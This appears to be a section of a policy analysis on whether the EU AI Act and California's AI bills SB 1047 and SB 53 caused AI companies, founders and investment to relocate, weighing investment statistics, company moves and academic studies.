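The study names the AI Act as an example of a law that many in the industry see as slowing experiments and adding compliance work. It does not report AI companies separately from other digital and deep technology firms, and it describes no company that left because of the Act. The timing also makes the Act an unlikely cause in most cases. The companies on EY's original list moved between 2010 and 2024, many several years before the interviews, and the Act entered into force only in August 2024. Well before that, between 2008 and 2021, nearly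 30 percent of Europe's "unicorns" (startups worth more than $1 billion) moved their headquarters abroad, according to an estimate cited by the European Investment Bank.

The sample limits what the interviews can prove about causes. EY warned that the sample was not representative, and it includes no companies that stayed. Those companies faced the same tax filings and privacy law, so comparing the two groups might have shown that regulation affected both about equally, or that it mattered more than founders remember. The 71 interviewees were also explaining, sometimes years later, a decision that most of them thought had turned out well.

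All 71 companies had moved only partially. Typically, a company created an American parent company, hired a sales team there and temporarily sent over one or more founders to meet investors and customers. Research and engineering stayed in the EU, where founders could hire skilled technical staff for less. Some of the American parent companies were little more than shells, which let the business present itself to investors and clients as American while its main operations remained in Europe.

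## Where companies, founders and investment went

Opponents of SB 1047 cited two figures to describe what California stood to lose: how many of the most promising AI companies had their headquarters there, and how much of the world's AI investment went to the San Francisco Bay Area. Newer versions of these figures show whether companies and investors turned away from California after its legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom signed SB 53 a year later. They cannot show what SB 1047 would have done, because Newsom vetoed it, and the investment figures end in 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

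### California's share of companies and investment

Encina Advisors and Newsom both credited California with 32 of the 50 leading AI companies. Encina took the number from the 2024 edition of the AI 50, Forbes magazine's yearly list of promising private companies. *Forbes AI 50 2026* (Ferretti, 2026) gives 33 for the 2026 edition. Private companies anywhere in the world have been eligible since 2023 (Forbes, 2026), so the two counts are comparable in that respect. But 20 of the 50 companies in 2026 were new to the list. If one company had moved from San Francisco to Austin while a new Californian startup replaced one from Boston, the total would have stayed the same.

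The investment figures come from Crunchbase, which tracks startup funding. Bay Area companies received $27.4 billion in 2023, or 52.6 percent of the worldwide total, according to Crunchbase data cited by Encina Advisors. In 2025 they received $126 billion out of $211 billion, about 60 percent, according to *AI Investment Doubles to $211B* (2026), a press release from the conference organiser HumanX, which published the data with Crunchbase. The 2023 figures count companies headquartered in the Bay Area, according to Ballard's *San Francisco is the epicenter for artificial intelligence* (2024), and the later figures appear to do the same.

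Crunchbase data give two different totals for world AI funding in 2023. The Bay Area's share that year implies about $52 billion, whereas TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with 163 billion in 2025* (2026) gives $65 billion. Crunchbase may have added funding rounds it learned of later, or widened its definition of an AI company. The Bay Area's share would have been as high in 2023 as in 2025 only if nearly nine-tenths of the extra $13 billion had gone there, so the share very probably rose.

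The region's share of funding rounds also grew. Crunchbase News' *The SF Bay Area Has Become The Undisputed Leader In AI Tech* (2024) reports a rise from 13 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, and The AI Economy's *Half of All VC Dollars Went to AI in 2025* puts the share at 22 percent in 2025. This growth began before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so relief at the veto cannot be the main explanation.

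Very large rounds account for most of the money invested. The AI Economy reported that in 2025, $113 billion of the Bay Area's $126 billion went to 92 companies that raised at least $100 million at a time. If 100 startups that each raised $5 million a year had moved to Texas, the Bay Area would have lost $500 million, and its share of world investment would have fallen by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The share of funding rounds is a better guide to where small companies are, because every round counts equally.

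For SB 1047, though, the large companies matter most, because few startups could have reached the bill's $100 million threshold without a very large funding round. Smaller companies might still have left because they misunderstood the bill or expected it to cover them as they grew, but their departures would barely change the totals.

Most American venture capital still went to California in 2025. NVCA (2026), the American venture capital association, counted $191.2 billion invested there, about 60 percent of the national total, compared with $12.8 billion in Texas. NVCA also estimated that about 30 percent of AI capital was circular, meaning that large cloud companies invested in model developers that were also their customers. Such deals are weak evidence of what investors think of California's laws.

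### Departures and threats in California

In 2025 OpenAI's leaders discussed leaving California, but the reason was the company's own restructuring. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*, they considered moving in case the state obstructed OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. $19 billion in funding depended on that plan. A spokesperson said OpenAI had no concrete plans to move.

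On 27 October 2025 the state agreed not to object to the plan. Its memorandum with OpenAI recorded that the nonprofit and its new for-profit company would both have their headquarters in California, and that OpenAI would keep hiring there (California Attorney General, 2025). The commitment is subject to the directors' legal duties, and the nonprofit need give only 21 days' written notice before consenting to move either headquarters out of the state. But OpenAI made the commitment four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and 14 months after predicting that SB 1047 would make engineers leave. The talk of moving may have been a bargaining position, as Amodei had said of similar talk about SB 1047.

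The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported in August 2026 that Google was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the work, had moved there. Some London staff were leaving, although Google said the city remained an important hub. California's SB 53 had been in force for seven months, while the United Kingdom had no general AI law. Google was moving to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, both based in San Francisco, and this evidently outweighed whatever burden SB 53 would impose.

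A founder's willingness to leave California is a poor guide to their view of AI regulation. Elon Musk, for example, moved Tesla to Texas years before SB 1047, then supported the bill. In 2025 The AI Economy listed his AI developer, xAI, among the Bay Area companies that had raised the largest funding rounds.

Several billionaires, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, left California for fear of a wealth tax, according to Ma (2026), in *Voters in Silicon Valley rejected the billionaire wealth tax*. Proposition 40, on the ballot in November 2026, would have taken 5 percent of the net worth of every billionaire who lived in the state on 1 January 2026. Newsom warned that the measure would drive the richest residents away, but he had not said the same of AI companies in his veto message on SB 1047. Voters rejected the proposition by 52.9 to 47.1 percent, according to Newsweek's *California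 voters reject billionaire tax, exposing democratic divide* (2026).

The tax depended on where a person lived, so people could avoid it entirely by moving in time. Someone worth $10 billion who stayed would have owed $500 million. People also had to decide by the cut-off date, ten months before the vote. AI companies faced no such deadline under SB 1047 and could wait for Newsom's decision. If few of them left in the summer of 2024, that does not show that they would have stayed had the bill become law.

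Google stayed in Mountain View after Brin left. But opponents of the tax argued that the way it treated private shares could force founders to sell controlling stakes in their companies. If an AI founder left California around the start of 2026, the tax is at least as plausible a reason as SB 53.

Texas overtook California in 2026 as the state with the most Fortune 500 headquarters, according to *This State Just Surpassed California to Become the New Capital* (Bolt, 2026), an article on the conservative website Townhall. The Fortune 500 ranks the largest American companies in all industries by revenue, so it is a poor measure of where AI startups are. No developer gave SB 1047 or SB 53 as its reason for any of the California moves and threats described above, but these are prominent cases, and a small company can leave without any press coverage.

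### Departures from the EU

Bird, a Dutch company whose software handles other companies' messages, calls and emails to customers, cited the AI Act when it said in February 2025 that it was moving most of its operations out of the Netherlands. Its chief executive, Robert Vis, listed "The AI Act, financing, compensation, taxes, employment law" as reasons running a company in Europe was hard (TNW, *Dutch unicorn Bird flees ‘overregulated’ Europe for ‘global hubs’*, 2025). Bird planned new offices in the United States, Singapore, Dubai and Istanbul, but kept an office in Lithuania and its tax base in the Netherlands.

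heise online's *Bird leaves EU* remarked that Vis's criticism was not very specific. Earlier that month Bird had cut 120 jobs, about a third of its workforce, partly because of new AI tools and partly to bring its teams closer to customers in the Americas and Asia. Its AI product was a chatbot for customer service, sales enquiries and support. Such chatbots generally fall outside the Act's high-risk category, and their main duty, to make clear that customers are dealing with a machine, did not yet apply. If Bird kept selling in Europe, it would have to meet that duty from Singapore as well.

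Job van der Voort runs Remote, a company that helps others employ staff abroad. In TNW's *‘I tell startups to leave Europe,’ says Dutch CEO* (2025), he blamed the EU for going "overboard on tech regulation". But Remote's founders had chosen San Francisco over the Netherlands in 2019, according to IO+'s *European tech exodus*. The Commission proposed the AI Act about two years later.

Most providers of the most advanced models signed the AI Act's code of practice, which suggests they meant to keep selling in Europe. Signing does not indicate where they do their research, because a developer can sign the code and train its models in the United States.

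Investors kept funding European AI companies, despite the fears expressed in the 2023 open letter, but they put far more money into American ones. OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026), which counts differently from Crunchbase, puts 2025 venture capital investment in AI firms at $194 billion in the United States, $15.8 billion in the EU and $13.8 billion in the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom came close to the EU's total with less than a sixth of its population and no equivalent of the AI Act, but London was a major centre of venture capital long before the Act.

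Europe has less AI investment than the United States mostly because it has less venture capital overall. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) compares venture capital across all industries between 2020 and 2025. American investment totaled €1.33 trillion, with 34 percent going to AI, while European investment totaled €252 billion, with 18 percent going to AI. That is about €450 billion for AI in the United States and €45 billion in Europe. If Europe had devoted the American share to AI, its total would have been about €86 billion, which would have closed only a tenth of the gap.

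The AI Act can hardly explain why Europe had a fifth as much venture capital to begin with. It might have lowered the share of European venture capital that went to AI, but that share has risen to 27 percent. EU investors' participation in AI deals above €25 million is only 26 percent, and most late-stage money comes from the United States and the United Kingdom. Founders who want to grow their companies therefore have a reason to follow investors abroad, whatever the Act requires.

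### Startup foundings after April 2021

The opponents' best evidence is a statistically significant fall in AI startup formation in the EU, relative to the United States, after the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The finding comes from Crunchbase data on more than 55,000 AI startups from 2005 to 2023, and it holds in further tests that include the rest of the world and account for the effects of the GDPR.

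This comparison uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of AI companies founded per year rose 10 percent in the EU, from 1,000 to 1,100, and 50 percent in the United States, from 2,000 to 3,000. The Act's estimated effect would be minus 40 percentage points, even though Europeans were founding more AI companies than before. That estimate is right only if European foundings would also have grown by 50 percent without the Act.

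The assumption is doubtful for these years because OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the boom that followed was strongest around San Francisco. AI companies there raised $14 billion in 2022 and nearly twice as much in 2023. American founders were close to the leading model developers, their former employees and their investors, so foundings in the United States might have grown faster even without the Commission's proposal. A gap that opened before November 2022 would be more convincing evidence against the Act.

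A comparison between fields within the EU would be better still. If foundings had fallen in high-risk fields such as hiring and education but not in marketing or video games, the Act would be a likely cause, since ChatGPT affected all of these fields. Databases such as Crunchbase also tend to add young companies late, often when they first raise money. If this takes longer in Europe, the databases will undercount European startups in the most recent years.

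Even a real fall in the number of new AI companies would not mean that companies had relocated. Some would-be founders may have taken their AI work to London or San Francisco, but others may have started a business without AI or kept their jobs.

### Research spending and patents

Tomić and Dragičević (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, a London School of Economics discussion paper. They asked why the EU spends a smaller share of its economic output on research and development than the United States does. Using data on 33 countries from 2005 to 2023, they estimated how much of the gap each of six factors could explain. Regulatory stringency accounted for 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −4.0 to 9.7 percent, so the true contribution could be zero. Fragmented capital markets accounted for 51 percent, the mix of industries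 for 48 percent and public research spending for 34 percent. The shares overlap and add up to more than 100 percent.

Tomić and Dragičević measured stringency with an OECD index of general product market regulation, and their data end before the AI Act entered into force, so the 1.7 percent is not an estimate of the Act's effect. Their categories also favour the other explanations. Total research spending includes government spending, so higher public spending raises the total by definition. Some of the fragmentation in European markets results from regulation, namely the 27 national systems that founders complained about to the European Investment Bank's interviewers.

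The paper's account of the timing is also doubtful. Tomić and Dragičević wrote that the gap in research spending widened gradually, from 0.82 percent of output in 2005 to 1.40 percent in 2023, without accelerating when the EU adopted any of the laws they studied. But by their own averages, the gap was 0.80 percent in 2015–17 and 1.33 percent in 2021–23, so nearly all of the widening came after 2017. The GDPR began to apply in 2018, but much else changed in those years, so the timing alone does not show that it caused the widening.

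They also counted AI patent applications at the European Patent Office. Applications from the EU were 98 percent higher in 2021 than the average for 2016 to 2020, compared with 79 percent for American ones. But the Act was proposed in April 2021, so much of the work behind that year's applications must have come before it, and the comparison includes no later years. A more careful test compared the EU with a weighted mix of countries whose earlier record resembled its own. AI's share of patents was 3.8 percentage points higher in the EU, a difference that chance could easily explain.

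To test whether talent was leaving Europe, the paper compared where inventors lived with where the applicants, usually their employers, were based. In 2022, inventors in the United States accounted for about 98 AI patent applications by EU applicants, while inventors in the EU accounted for about 77 by American applicants. Tomić and Dragičević took this as a net flow of talent towards Europe, although the difference had shrunk by more than half since 2018. But these figures do not track people's movements. A French researcher who has moved to California and works for an American company counts as an American inventor with an American employer, so the figures miss the people whose departure worries European governments.
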